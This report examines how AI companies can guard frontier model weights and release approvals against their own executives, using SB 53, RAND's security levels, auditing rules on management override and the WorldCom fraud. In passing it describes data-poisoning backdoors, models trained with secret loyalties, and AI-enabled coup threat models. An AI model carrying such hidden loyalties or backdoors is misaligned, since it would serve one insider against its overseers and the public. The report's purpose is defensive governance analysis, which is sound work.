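# Internal controls over frontier model weights and release approvals when executives are the risk

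## What the controls protect, and why executives are a special case

Internal controls over frontier AI models are the procedures an AI company uses to decide who may access a model's weights and who must agree before the model goes into use. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and a small number of companies build them. These companies design most of their controls on the assumption that senior managers are honest and will enforce the rules on everyone else. That assumption fails if a chief executive or another senior officer wants to misuse a model, bypass a safety check or mislead the board.

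### Model weights and three ways to abuse them

SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, defines a model's weights as the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how inputs become outputs (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The weights are computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run or alter the model without asking the company that trained it.

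*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the insider threat as the danger that employees or contractors with privileged access will misuse a model, steal a copy of it or maliciously modify it. The developer loses control of a stolen copy, because whoever holds it can train away its safety measures and the developer cannot switch it off. The theft may also go unnoticed, since the original still works as before.

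Secretly changing a model's weights leaves the files in place but makes them untrustworthy. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use information security terms to classify theft as a failure of confidentiality and tampering as a failure of integrity. Crude tampering is fairly easy to catch. If someone adds random noise to the weights, the model's error rate jumps, and engineers can compare the model with checkpoints saved during training. Behaviour planted through the training data is much harder to detect. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

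In unrestricted use, an insider runs the model on the company's own machines without the filters and monitoring that apply to customers, and neither copies nor changes it. AI companies often already have a guardrail-free model, a version without the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Such versions have legitimate uses. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used one in a trial that measured how much its Mythos Preview model could help people with virology protocols. Insiders also get new models early. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch.

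A safeguard against one of these abuses may do nothing about another. Software that blocks large file transfers does not stop someone from querying a guardrail-free model through an approved interface, and a log of those queries will not show that someone copied the weights to a drive.

### Release approvals

A release approval is the formal decision that a model may be deployed, inside the company or to the public. SB 53 uses "deploy" more narrowly, to mean making a model available to a third party, so use by the company's own staff does not count. But the statute still covers internal use. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model or to use it extensively internally. The statute requires "internal governance practices"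 to carry this out and lets the company decide whose approval is required.

An executive would have a better chance of skipping an approval unnoticed if it were for internal use rather than public release. For a public release, the developer must publish a transparency report no later than the launch, and outsiders can then test the product. For internal use, SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, by default every three months, and the office keeps those summaries confidential.

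### What an internal control is

An internal control is a procedure inside an organisation meant to prevent or detect error, misuse or fraud. The most familiar examples come from accounting. Suppose a purchasing clerk requests a $40,000 payment to a supplier. A manager checks the invoice and approves the payment. At the end of the month, a bookkeeper who had no part in either step reconciles the accounts by comparing the company's records with the bank statement line by line.

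The manager's approval is a preventive control, because the money cannot move without it. The bookkeeper's reconciliation is a detective control, because it reveals a payment to the wrong account after the money has gone. Giving these steps to different people is called segregation of duties. It stops any one person from requesting, approving, carrying out and recording the same transaction, so a dishonest clerk has to deceive two colleagues or recruit them. The arrangement applies to AI with little change. An engineer requests access to the weights, somebody else grants it, and a third person reads the access log.

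The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, publishes a standard reference on internal control, known as the Green Book. The current edition, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), emphasizes preventive controls. These suit model weights because nobody can recall a copied file, whereas a bank can sometimes recall a transfer. The draft of that edition, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2024), makes management responsible for designing and implementing the controls, with oversight from a separate body. This arrangement works for controlling clerks, but it leaves managers subject to rules that they wrote and can rewrite.

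Suppose in the payment example the finance director tells the manager that the supplier needs its money today, and later tells the bookkeeper not to worry about the odd-looking entry. All three people have done their jobs, but the segregation of duties has achieved nothing. Accountants call this management override, the use of senior authority to set aside a control that binds everyone else.

Programmes against insider threats tend to overlook executives. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report to regulators on background checks for high-risk roles, breaches of security rules and the number of staff flagged for concerning behaviour. These measures are sensible against a spy or an aggrieved employee, but they are less informative about a chief executive, because the people who do the vetting and flagging ultimately report to that executive. Protection is modest even against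 ordinary staff. Anthropic conceded in its risk report of February 2026, which Delaney and colleagues quote, that stopping sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

### Three kinds of executive risk

"Executive risk" covers at least three kinds of conduct, and they call for different controls.

In *misuse for power*, an executive uses or alters a model to gain personal or political power. He might privately run a model without guardrails to plan a hacking campaign, or have a model trained to have a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve him. This happens in the computer systems, so the controls that matter are mostly technical: access limits he cannot lift alone and records he cannot erase.

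*A skipped or weakened sign-off.* The motive here is commercial, and the executive may be sincere. For example, when a competitor is about to launch and the test results are ambiguous, the executive might ask the safety team to shorten the evaluation or accept a lower bar. Restricting access to the weights doesn't help, because everyone involved has legitimate access. The company needs a second person with enough standing to refuse, and a way for the refusal to reach the board. Delaney and colleagues observe that the period of internal-only use has shortened since GPT-4, and that outside testers had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release, though OpenAI's own testing may have run longer. A short schedule doesn't prove that anyone skipped a step, but it does make objections harder to raise.

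*False information.* An executive gives the board, the auditors or the government a false picture, for instance by telling directors that a model passed tests which it failed. Nobody has touched the model, and the approval may look valid on paper because the directors did vote, but they had no source of facts independent of the person briefing them. SB 53, in the text reproduced by AGORA, partly addresses this by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. But the prohibition applies to the developer, and it does not mention what an officer tells the company's own directors.

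The kinds overlap in practice, because an executive with illicit access to a model will probably have to lie about it eventually. It is still useful to ask which kinds a given control would stop.

### The Forethought argument

The most developed case for worrying that people will misuse AI to gain power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. The report starts from the observation that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and their ability to refuse spreads power through society. AI that could replace those people would remove this constraint. The report names three risk factors. Institutions might adopt AI systems that obey only the institution's leader; systems might have secret loyalties; and a few people might gain exclusive access to capabilities that help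 in seizing power, such as weapons design, strategic planning and cyber offence.

The third factor bears most directly on access controls. As models become more dangerous, a responsible company restricts who may use them, excluding first the public and then most of its employees. The restrictions may not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored access on grounds of productivity or legal liability, and staff would find it hard to refuse. Measures meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability can therefore leave very few people with access to it. Senior figures also influence how the company allocates its computing power, and so how much work a model can do for them. Human researchers now need access and might notice something wrong, but they may no longer be there once AI systems can carry out AI research themselves.

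The paper therefore treats insiders as the most significant security threat, especially senior executives who have, or can demand, the permissions needed to reach guardrail-free models or insert secret loyalties. It concludes that security must be "robust to even the most senior insiders". A system that keeps out foreign intelligence services would fail this requirement if the chief executive could obtain an exemption by asking.

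Forethought also describes how a commercial decision could make later misuse of AI easier. In one of its scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want further ethical constraints, but management persuades the company that these would harm productivity. Nobody has plotted anything at this point, but the system will now comply with unethical requests that break no law, which might include a request to insert a secret loyalty.

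The authors grant that a leader bent on taking power might simply remove the safeguards, but they give reasons for building them anyway. Some safeguards, such as terms in a contract with a government, can't be undone without another party's consent. Others are hard to remove without a good excuse, and a leader has no such excuse if the measure barely reduces productivity. The authors also suspect that many people who would seize power are opportunists who act only when they see an opening. That claim is a guess about character and seems to me too strong to rely on much, but it doesn't need to hold for everyone to justify a control that imposes little burden.

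### What sets executives apart from other insiders

Banerjee and Aarne reach a similar view. Among the actors who might tamper with a frontier model, they rank nation-states as the most likely and insiders as a class as only "moderately likely", but they single out executives within that class for particular scrutiny. They reason that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a legitimate business need, and may influence the internal reviews that would examine their conduct.

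For these reasons, an executive can defeat both kinds of control in the payment example. The executive can override the preventive control, give a plausible excuse that keeps anyone from asking questions, and undermine the detective control by influencing the review. With model weights, an engineer who downloads a set at midnight would be expected to explain why, while a chief executive who asks for the same files can say that he is preparing a demonstration for an investor.

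SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", but an executive may be the person who authorises transfers. Banerjee and Aarne write that where no foreign government is involved, prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute on hacking. To their knowledge, no court has tested the Act on employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold.

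Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. These cases of corporate deception support the worry about false information given to boards and regulators, but that is a narrower claim than the one they are cited for. They are little evidence of whether an executive would use a model to take political power.

### Doubts about the focus on executives

The most serious scenarios are forecasts. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, which it judged to be far beyond the systems of April 2025. Its argument also predicts restricted access to models, and a later event partly matches this. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. This restriction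 is not evidence that any executive abused their access.

In a later interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson was cautious about the route through a company. He said a well-hidden secret loyalty would be very hard to get away with at present, because models behave erratically, training leaves records, and a test invented five years later could expose the plot if anyone had kept the weights. Military equipment would also run on many specialised systems, which someone controlling a general-purpose model would still have to take over. Asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, he gave 10% but called the figure "very made up", so it is best read as a sign that he takes the risk seriously. He reasoned roughly that an executive's willingness to do something egregious and the technical success of the plan might each have a chance of about 40%, which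 multiplies to 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since a head of state could also attempt a coup.

Another doubt, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge, is that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to training pipelines, data and weights, and their actions attract less notice than an executive's. Davidson told AXRP that the staff best placed to insert a secret loyalty are probably those who do post-training, the late stage that shapes a model's personality and goals, because they could add an unreported step at the end. This is a good reason not to monitor only executives. But an executive who wants to alter a model also needs skilled people to do the work, and any of them may refuse or talk. Companies have this protection now, perhaps without having planned it. It will weaken if AI systems take over the work, because executives will depend less on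 engineers' skill.

Finally, a company needs someone who can decide quickly. SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to tell the authorities about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a committee that needs two days to convene would be too slow. Forethought concedes that many of its proposed security measures could reduce productivity. A company can reduce this problem by letting one officer shut a model down alone but requiring several people to open access or approve a release. However, releasing a repaired version of a model already in public use would also require several approvals, and users would remain exposed to the fault while the company collected them.

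## Management override: how authority defeats internal controls

Financial auditors have long had to allow for the possibility that the person committing a fraud also runs the company. Their professional standards require them to presume a risk of management override in every business they audit, even one with well-designed controls and reputable executives. The standards concern money, but the reasons for the presumption apply to any organisation in which some people give orders to others.

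### Why auditors presume the risk

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt, warns in *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) that auditors are more likely to miss a fraud by management than one by employees. Managers can often manipulate the records, or override the controls that would stop a subordinate from committing a similar fraud. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States, adds in *AS 2401* that managers can order employees to carry out a fraud or ask for their help, and that the controls may appear to be working throughout. *ISA 240 (Revised)* applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

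A second American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, requires auditors to include management override among the fraud risks at every company. Every fraud risk counts as a "significant risk", which calls for special attention in the audit. Auditors decide whether a risk is significant before they consider the company's controls, so a company can't remove override from the list by showing that its controls are good. The international standard has the same effect. According to an online guide by Ciferi, auditors may rebut the standard's presumption of fraud in revenue if they document their reasons, but they may never rebut the risk of override. This is less harsh than it sounds, because strong controls give auditors good evidence about the staff they bind but only weak evidence about an executive who can suspend them.

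The rule also spares the auditor from having to accuse anyone, because every company gets the same tests. When an audit team discusses how fraud might happen, AS 2110 requires its members to set aside any belief that management is honest, but under AS 2401 they should not assume dishonesty either. If an AI company reviews its chief executive's access to model weights only when somebody becomes suspicious, the review is harder to order because it amounts to an accusation.

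AS 2401 requires auditors to perform three tests specifically for management override. In one, they examine journal entries, the records that move amounts between accounts. Routine entries for sales or wages pass through ordinary controls, but a senior manager may be able to have an extra one made by hand as the accounts close. Auditors pick out unusual entries, such as late ones with no explanation or ones made by somebody who doesn't normally make them, and ask for the supporting documents. They must do this even if the controls over journal entries are working well.

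Auditors also look for bias in estimates. For instance, a company has to estimate how many customers will never pay, and an executive can raise this year's profit by guessing low. The auditor compares last year's estimates with what happened. One bad guess is weak evidence of bias, but if most of the errors make the company look better, someone may be skewing the estimates.

The remaining test concerns large transactions outside the normal course of business. The auditor reads the contract, checks whether the right people approved it, and asks why the company made the deal. A sale to a customer who could never pay may serve only to make the accounts look better.

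If these tests turn up evidence of fraud by senior management, the auditor should report it directly to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, before issuing an opinion on them. The tests can still miss fraud. AS 2401 acknowledges that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not specially trained to do so, and that several people telling the same false story can persuade an auditor who has done everything properly. By January 2025 the PCAOB was considering whether to revise the standard.

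### Five ways to defeat a control

An executive can defeat a control by granting an exception, replacing whoever operates it, redefining the rule, withholding information or pressing subordinates to agree. One episode may involve several of these. Auditors mostly see override through the traces it leaves in the accounts.

Almost every control needs a provision for exceptions, because a rule without any will eventually block urgent work. An engineer might need access to the weights at three in the morning to repair a public service. The provision becomes dangerous when the executive who wants an exception also grants it. The executive hasn't broken the rule, and the staff who carry out the instruction can point to a valid authorisation. Exceptions also tend to last longer than the reasons for them. A chief executive who gets unmonitored access for an investor demonstration may still have it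 a year later, because nobody wanted to ask for it back.

If a controller won't grant an exception, an executive may be able to replace them. Accounting research provides some statistical evidence of this. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) compared US companies accused of accounting fraud with similar companies where no fraud had come to light. Of the accused companies, 26% changed their outside auditor between their last honest accounts and their last fraudulent ones, against 12% of the others over the same period. Some of those auditors may have resigned, and about three-quarters of the accused companies kept theirs, so the figure is only a warning sign. At an AI company, management might not need to dismiss anyone. It could put the safety team under the product manager whose launches the team reviews, and an outsider would have trouble telling this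 from an ordinary reorganisation.

Changing a rule can be safer for an executive than breaking it. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model that scores above a certain level on a test of hacking ability, and its new model does. Management could decide that the test overstates the danger and raise the limit. A reviewer comparing the release with the policy would then find no violation. Management might also be right about the test. AS 2401 describes a similar case in accounting, where managers persuade themselves that a false figure is merely an aggressive reading of a complicated rule. Timing is often the best clue to whether an objection to a test is sincere, since the company could have raised a sincere one before seeing the result.

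An executive can defeat a control by withholding information, without changing the rule or replacing the person who enforces it. The board still votes on the release, but the summary the directors receive omits the evaluation that went badly. An executive can also limit which employees the directors or auditors meet. AS 2401 lists restrictions on an auditor's access to people or information, as well as unreasonable deadlines, among the signs of possible fraud. A tight deadline can have much the same effect as a missing document, because a director who receives 300 pages the evening before a vote won't read most of them.

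Pressure on subordinates defeats segregation of duties because people who all depend on the same executive for pay and promotion may not feel able to refuse. Even without a threat, a subordinate may agree because the executive is usually right or promises that the arrangement will last only one quarter. Each person's agreement also makes the next person's refusal look odder.

### WorldCom

WorldCom was a US telephone and data company whose largest expense was "line costs", the fees it paid other carriers to use their networks. In 2000 it was heading for lower profits than investors expected. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, had staff reduce the reported line costs, first by drawing down reserves set aside for bills still to come and then, from early 2001, by moving part of the costs into accounts meant for capital spending.

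A company deducts an ordinary expense from its profit immediately but spreads the cost of an asset over the years of its use. If it treats a $500 million fee as an asset with a ten-year life, this year's profit falls by only $50 million. A company can properly account for a new cable this way, but not for last month's fee for using somebody else's cable, so Sullivan was in effect redefining what counted as an expense.

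WorldCom had the usual controls, including an outside auditor, an internal audit department and an audit committee. But two of the accountants who made the entries worked for managers who answered to Sullivan. In October 2000 they were uneasy enough to consider resigning, but Sullivan reassured them and they stayed. Both later pleaded guilty to fraud. In 2003 an investigative committee set up by WorldCom's board reported that staff had also refused the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, access to the computerised general ledger, the company's master record of entries. Andersen knew it wasn't getting full cooperation but did not tell the audit committee.

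Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit, also reported to Sullivan for most purposes. Her department worked mainly on operational efficiency and left the accounts to Andersen. In the spring of 2002, her team began a review of capital spending and found large sums that managers called "prepaid capacity" but could not explain. The team got access to the ledger and traced the money to line costs. In June, Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the review until later in the year. She went instead to the chairman of the audit committee and to KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen. When her team questioned the executive in charge of the accounting staff, he admitted that he had nothing to support the entries.

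The board dismissed Sullivan, and on 25 June 2002 WorldCom announced that it had wrongly recorded about $3.8 billion of expenses as capital spending. It filed for bankruptcy the following month. The investigating committee eventually counted more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries. Sullivan pleaded guilty and testified against the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, who denied knowing about the fraud. A jury convicted Ebbers in 2005.

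Cooper's formal position was weak because Sullivan was her boss, but her team could see the original records and she had someone above him to tell. An internal audit team at an AI company would need the same two things, with access logs and test results in place of the ledger. The case also shows the risk of relying on a single brave employee, because the false entries had continued for about twenty months by the time Cooper acted.

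### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, about a month after WorldCom's announcement. The Act applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities, so most of it does not cover a privately held AI company.

The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must now personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud involving management. Knowingly certifying a false report can be a crime. A dishonest executive can still sign, and the signature won't reveal the fraud. But certification makes it harder for executives to claim later that the accounts were someone else's job, which may deter the cautious ones and helps prosecutors pursue those who sign anyway.

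The Act also made the outside auditor answer to an audit committee of independent directors, which must appoint it, set its fee and oversee its work. An executive can no longer simply dismiss a firm that asks awkward questions. The Act also forbids officers to mislead or coerce the auditor. Under these rules, Andersen would have had a clearer duty to WorldCom's audit committee when staff denied it access to the ledger, though it could have complained to the committee under the old rules too.

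The audit committee must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to complain about accounting, and the Act prohibits retaliation against staff who report suspected fraud on shareholders. An accountant who is uneasy about pressure from an executive therefore has someone else to approach. The protection against retaliation concerns financial wrongdoing, so an engineer who objects to a skipped safety test can't count on it unless the company has also deceived its investors.

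It is harder to establish whether the Act reduced misreporting. Beasley and colleagues declined to judge, because only 61 of the 347 companies in their sample had issued fraudulent accounts for periods after 2002. They had a little evidence on section 404, which requires management to assess the company's internal controls every year and auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion. In the few cases they could check, auditors had called the controls effective unless the company had already announced a correction to its accounts, so the opinions gave no advance warning.

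Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, studied milder manipulation across many companies. They found that managers' use of accounting adjustments to shape profits rose until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, then fell. Over the later period, managers made more use of "real" earnings management, which changes the business itself to reach a target, for example by cutting research spending. The study can't isolate the Act's effect, because the accounting scandals and the collapse of Arthur Andersen would have made executives more careful anyway. But some managers plausibly moved to a method that broke no accounting rule. An AI company might see a similar shift if it required many signatures for a public release and few for internal use.

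### Evidence from detected fraud

Beasley and colleagues drew their main sample from enforcement releases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies, issued between 1998 and 2007. COSO, a private group of accounting organisations that publishes guidance on internal control, sponsored the study. The researchers identified 347 companies that the SEC had accused of fraudulent financial reporting. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of cases, the chief financial officer in 65%, and at least one of the two in 89%. An earlier study for COSO, covering 1987 to 1997, had put the last figure at 83%.

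These are allegations, and in most cases the people and companies named neither admitted nor denied them. Accounting fraud is also likely to involve senior people, since they are responsible for the accounts. Still, in most of these companies, controls that relied on an honest chief executive and finance chief would have rested on a doubtful assumption. Audit committees that looked better on paper might not have helped. Nearly all the companies had an audit committee, whether or not the SEC had accused them of fraud, and in both groups it had about three members and met nearly four times a year.

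*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers a wider range of wrongdoing, including theft by junior staff. The ACFE asked examiners to describe the largest fraud case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and received 2,402 usable answers. The results differ sharply by the perpetrator's rank.

| Main perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Dismissed | No punishment |
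|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |

Part of the gap in losses probably arises because ACFE records the size of the misstatement as the loss in financial statement fraud. This kind of fraud appeared in 20% of cases from executive departments but 6% of cases overall. The gap in duration doesn't depend on how losses are counted, and it is more relevant to AI. Executives' frauds ran for nearly two years before anyone detected them, about three times as long as those of ordinary employees.

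Examiners named override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of all cases, and the share was about the same at every rank, so "override" in this survey includes junior staff getting round controls as well as the use of senior authority. The executives' cases stood out for a poor "tone at the top" (the example leaders set), which examiners blamed in 20% of them, against 7% overall. The survey also supports the worry about pressure and collusion, since frauds with three or more perpetrators had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for a person acting alone.

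Neither sample can show how common fraud is, because both contain only cases that somebody caught. The SEC has limited staff and may prefer cases it expects to win. ACFE's examiners each reported their largest case, which leaves out smaller ones. If executives hide fraud better than other employees do, or can stop an investigation, 16% understates their share. Investigators may also look harder at executives because the sums are bigger, which would raise the figure. A control that deters fraud produces no case to count, so a survey of failures provides little evidence of how often the control succeeds.

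*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates how much fraud goes undetected. When the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny. The paper compares how much fraud came to light at those companies and at others, and concludes that only about a third of corporate fraud is detected in normal times. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. If the estimate is even roughly right, an absence of known cases is weak evidence of honesty. This also applies to AI companies, where fewer outsiders are looking and nobody has collected the cases.

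### How far the comparison with accounting goes

A company can restate false accounts. After WorldCom's announcement, accountants could work out from the ledger what the company had really earned. Financial fraud is still not fully reversible, since more than half of the organisations in ACFE's survey recovered none of the money they lost. But once investors know the truth, the false figures stop misleading them, whereas a stolen copy of a model's weights remains just as useful to the thief after everyone has learned of the theft.

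Auditing's usual timetable suits some AI controls but not others. Financial auditors do much of their testing after the event, often at the end of a quarter or year. That may be soon enough to discover that an executive has been weakening release approvals, if the company can still withdraw the model from its service. But if someone has copied the weights, a review after a delay like the 23 months in ACFE's survey could only document the loss.

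Accounting also has settled standards. Once KPMG and the directors understood what WorldCom had done with its line costs, they could decide within days that it was wrong, because the rules already covered how to treat such a fee. Model safety has no equivalent body of rules. Two competent researchers may disagree about whether a test result makes a model too dangerous to release, and the company usually writes the policy that decides the matter. An executive therefore has much more freedom to redefine the rule than Sullivan did, and a reviewer is more likely to mistake an honest disagreement for misconduct.

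Financial transactions leave evidence outside the company. An auditor who doubts a sale can ask the customer about it, and a bank has its own record of a payment. If an executive privately queries a model without guardrails on the company's own machines, the only record may be a log kept by the executive's own staff. If the company rents its computing power, the cloud provider knows how much it used, but that won't show what anyone asked the model to do.

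The auditor's review of estimates may transfer to model releases better than one would expect. Before a release, a developer predicts what the model can do and how well the safeguards will hold. A year later, a reviewer could compare those predictions with test results and known misuse. If the errors nearly always favoured an earlier release, the directors would have reason to distrust the next assessment, without settling the scientific argument or proving anyone's intent. The review would work best where the motive is commercial pressure, which is common in accounting fraud too. The motives that Beasley and colleagues list in the SEC cases include meeting earnings expectations and raising new finance.

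### Five questions to ask of a control

An outsider with no technical knowledge can ask five questions based on the ways a control can be defeated. For example, an AI company might have a rule that nobody may use a model without guardrails until the head of security has approved the request.

1. **Who appoints the controller?** If the chief executive can dismiss the head of security, or decide her bonus, her approval is only as independent as her willingness to lose the job. It would help if the board had to agree to her removal.

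2. **Who can grant an exception?** The answer should never be the person who benefits from it. An exception should also have an end date, so that someone must ask again if it is still necessary.

3. **Who sees the record?** A log of every query is little use if only the executive's own subordinates read it, or if he can have it deleted. Somebody outside his chain of command needs to see the original, since a summary can leave things out.

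4. **Who can stop the action?** The head of security may have the right to object but no power to block the request. That might do for a release planned for next month. For an action that takes minutes and can't be undone, the system has to wait for her approval.

5. **Who learns of a refusal?** If she says no and only the chief executive hears about it, he can ask her deputy, or wait and ask her successor. A refusal should reach a director or somebody else he doesn't control. The two accountants at WorldCom had misgivings in October 2000, and the audit committee learned of the entries in June 2002.

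## Access to model weights: splitting authority among several people

To keep any one person from controlling its model weights, a company can require multi-party authorization, a technical rule that blocks an action, such as accessing the weights, until a set number of separate people approve it. This applies segregation of duties to a computer system. An executive who wants to get around the rule has to win over the approvers or change the system that counts their approvals.

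### How one request works

Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes a non-binding list from October 2024 of security measures the company then planned for its more dangerous models. Many of them were already in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the controls in use by February 2026. Together, the two documents cover every stage of a request for access to model weights, such as one from an engineer who needs to load a saved copy of an unreleased model to find out why it keeps crashing.

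She first states a reason, which the 2024 plan required for every grant of access. A useful reason names the model, the task and the machine. "Debugging" is too vague for a reviewer to compare later with what she actually did.

She then proves who she is with a hardware security key, a small device she must have with her. The key works only with the company's genuine login page, so a thief can't collect her credentials with a fake one. Anthropic also accepts logins to these systems only from devices it manages, and it rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. These checks would stop most people who had stolen her password, but they don't test whether her reason for seeking access is honest.

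A second employee now has to approve the request for access to the weights. A good approver asks whether the task needs direct access, because Anthropic's 2024 plan also called for research tools that work without it.

If the approver agrees, the engineer receives a temporary permission that covers only what the task requires. The 2024 plan was meant to remove "persistent, high-privilege access", meaning permissions that stay open indefinitely. Someone with such a permission can use it months after the approval, for a different purpose, without asking anyone.

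Anthropic collects its security logs centrally and uses software to search them for unusual patterns. For this request, the log should record who asked, who approved, what the engineer opened and when. The log is the detective control, and it is useful only if someone compares its entries with the stated reason for the request.

Finally, the engineer's permission to access the weights needs an end date. Anthropic requires privileged cloud accounts to authenticate again every hour, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen session, but this confirms the user's identity without requiring a new approval. Ending the permission also doesn't remove a copy the engineer has already made, so Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. At a hypothetical limit of 100 megabits per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 44 hours to copy out, and somebody might notice during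 that time.

If the chief executive makes the same request, nearly every step works as designed and lets him through, so only the approver can stop him. His reason sounds plausible, his hardware key is genuine, and the log shows a properly approved visit. Anthropic's public description requires "a second employee" and sets no condition on that person's rank or reporting line, although the company withheld some details from it. The chief executive may not need to make the request himself, since he can tell an engineer to make it. If he only wants to use the model, he can do so through an approved interface without opening the files.

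A published list also describes how controls should work, which may not be how they work in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a lapse in a different safeguard. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Nobody has alleged that an executive arranged this, but it shows that a safeguard can be off for most of a year at a company that has publicly described it.

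### RAND's five security levels

Whether controls are good enough depends on whom the company wants to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, proposes a common scale of five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and senior staff at AI companies. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to help steal weights, which range from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed takeover of a data centre.

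| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept on servers only; hardware keys; logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; no persistent access; interfaces that make copying hard |
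| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware protection for logs; a delay of at least a day before certain code changes |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No one works on the system alone; no way to recover a lost key |

RAND intended the levels as a benchmark, not a certification standard. In 2024, it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed most about the last two.

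RAND's security levels begin to address insiders at SL3. Up to SL2, RAND considers them one of the biggest remaining risks. To reduce this risk, RAND recommends allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 to work freely with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. People with access to the weights would undergo extensive screening every six months. Sensitive actions would require a security review beforehand, and at least two people would have to approve changes to sensitive code.

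SL3 also uses limits that don't depend on anyone's judgement. RAND suggests, as one option, letting each approved researcher take one gigabyte of output a month from the machine that holds the weights. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy might be nearly as useful, and recommends assuming that the valuable part is at most a tenth of the full size. One person would then need about eight years, but 50 people using their full quotas would need only two months. An executive probably couldn't recruit 50 people to steal the weights, but might be able to get one researcher's quota raised fiftyfold.

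Under RAND's SL3, several people must approve making a full copy of the weights, including "a key executive stakeholder" such as the chief information security officer. This makes sense against junior employees who conspire, because they would have to deceive someone senior, but it is weaker against a chief executive, because one of the approvers may report directly to him.

RAND's 38 attack vectors include "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of an organisation's leaders cooperate with an attacker. Its measures against leaders come mainly at SL4. They include a security team that can refuse leaders as well as developers, and instructions for staff on how to report a senior official outside the company, for example to the FBI. A company could therefore adopt the insider controls of SL3 and still have little protection against its own chief executive.

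*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's 2024 framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, using five similar levels and identifying 44 attack vectors. These insights are harder to secure than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that few people know the whole of anything important. This is difficult to impose on executives, whose jobs may require an overview. Better techniques also make a rival model cheaper to build. According to the report, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A senior person who leaves with the know-how therefore has less need to steal the weights, although they still need a great deal of hardware.

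### Requiring any k of n people

The two-person rule generalizes to k-of-n authorization, in which any k of n designated approvers can authorize an action. Under a 2-of-3 rule, work can continue if one approver is ill, and one dishonest approver can't act alone. A 3-of-3 rule protects against two dishonest approvers, but one absence blocks all approvals. A k-of-n rule tolerates n − k absences and k − 1 dishonest approvers, so a company can't improve both without appointing more people.

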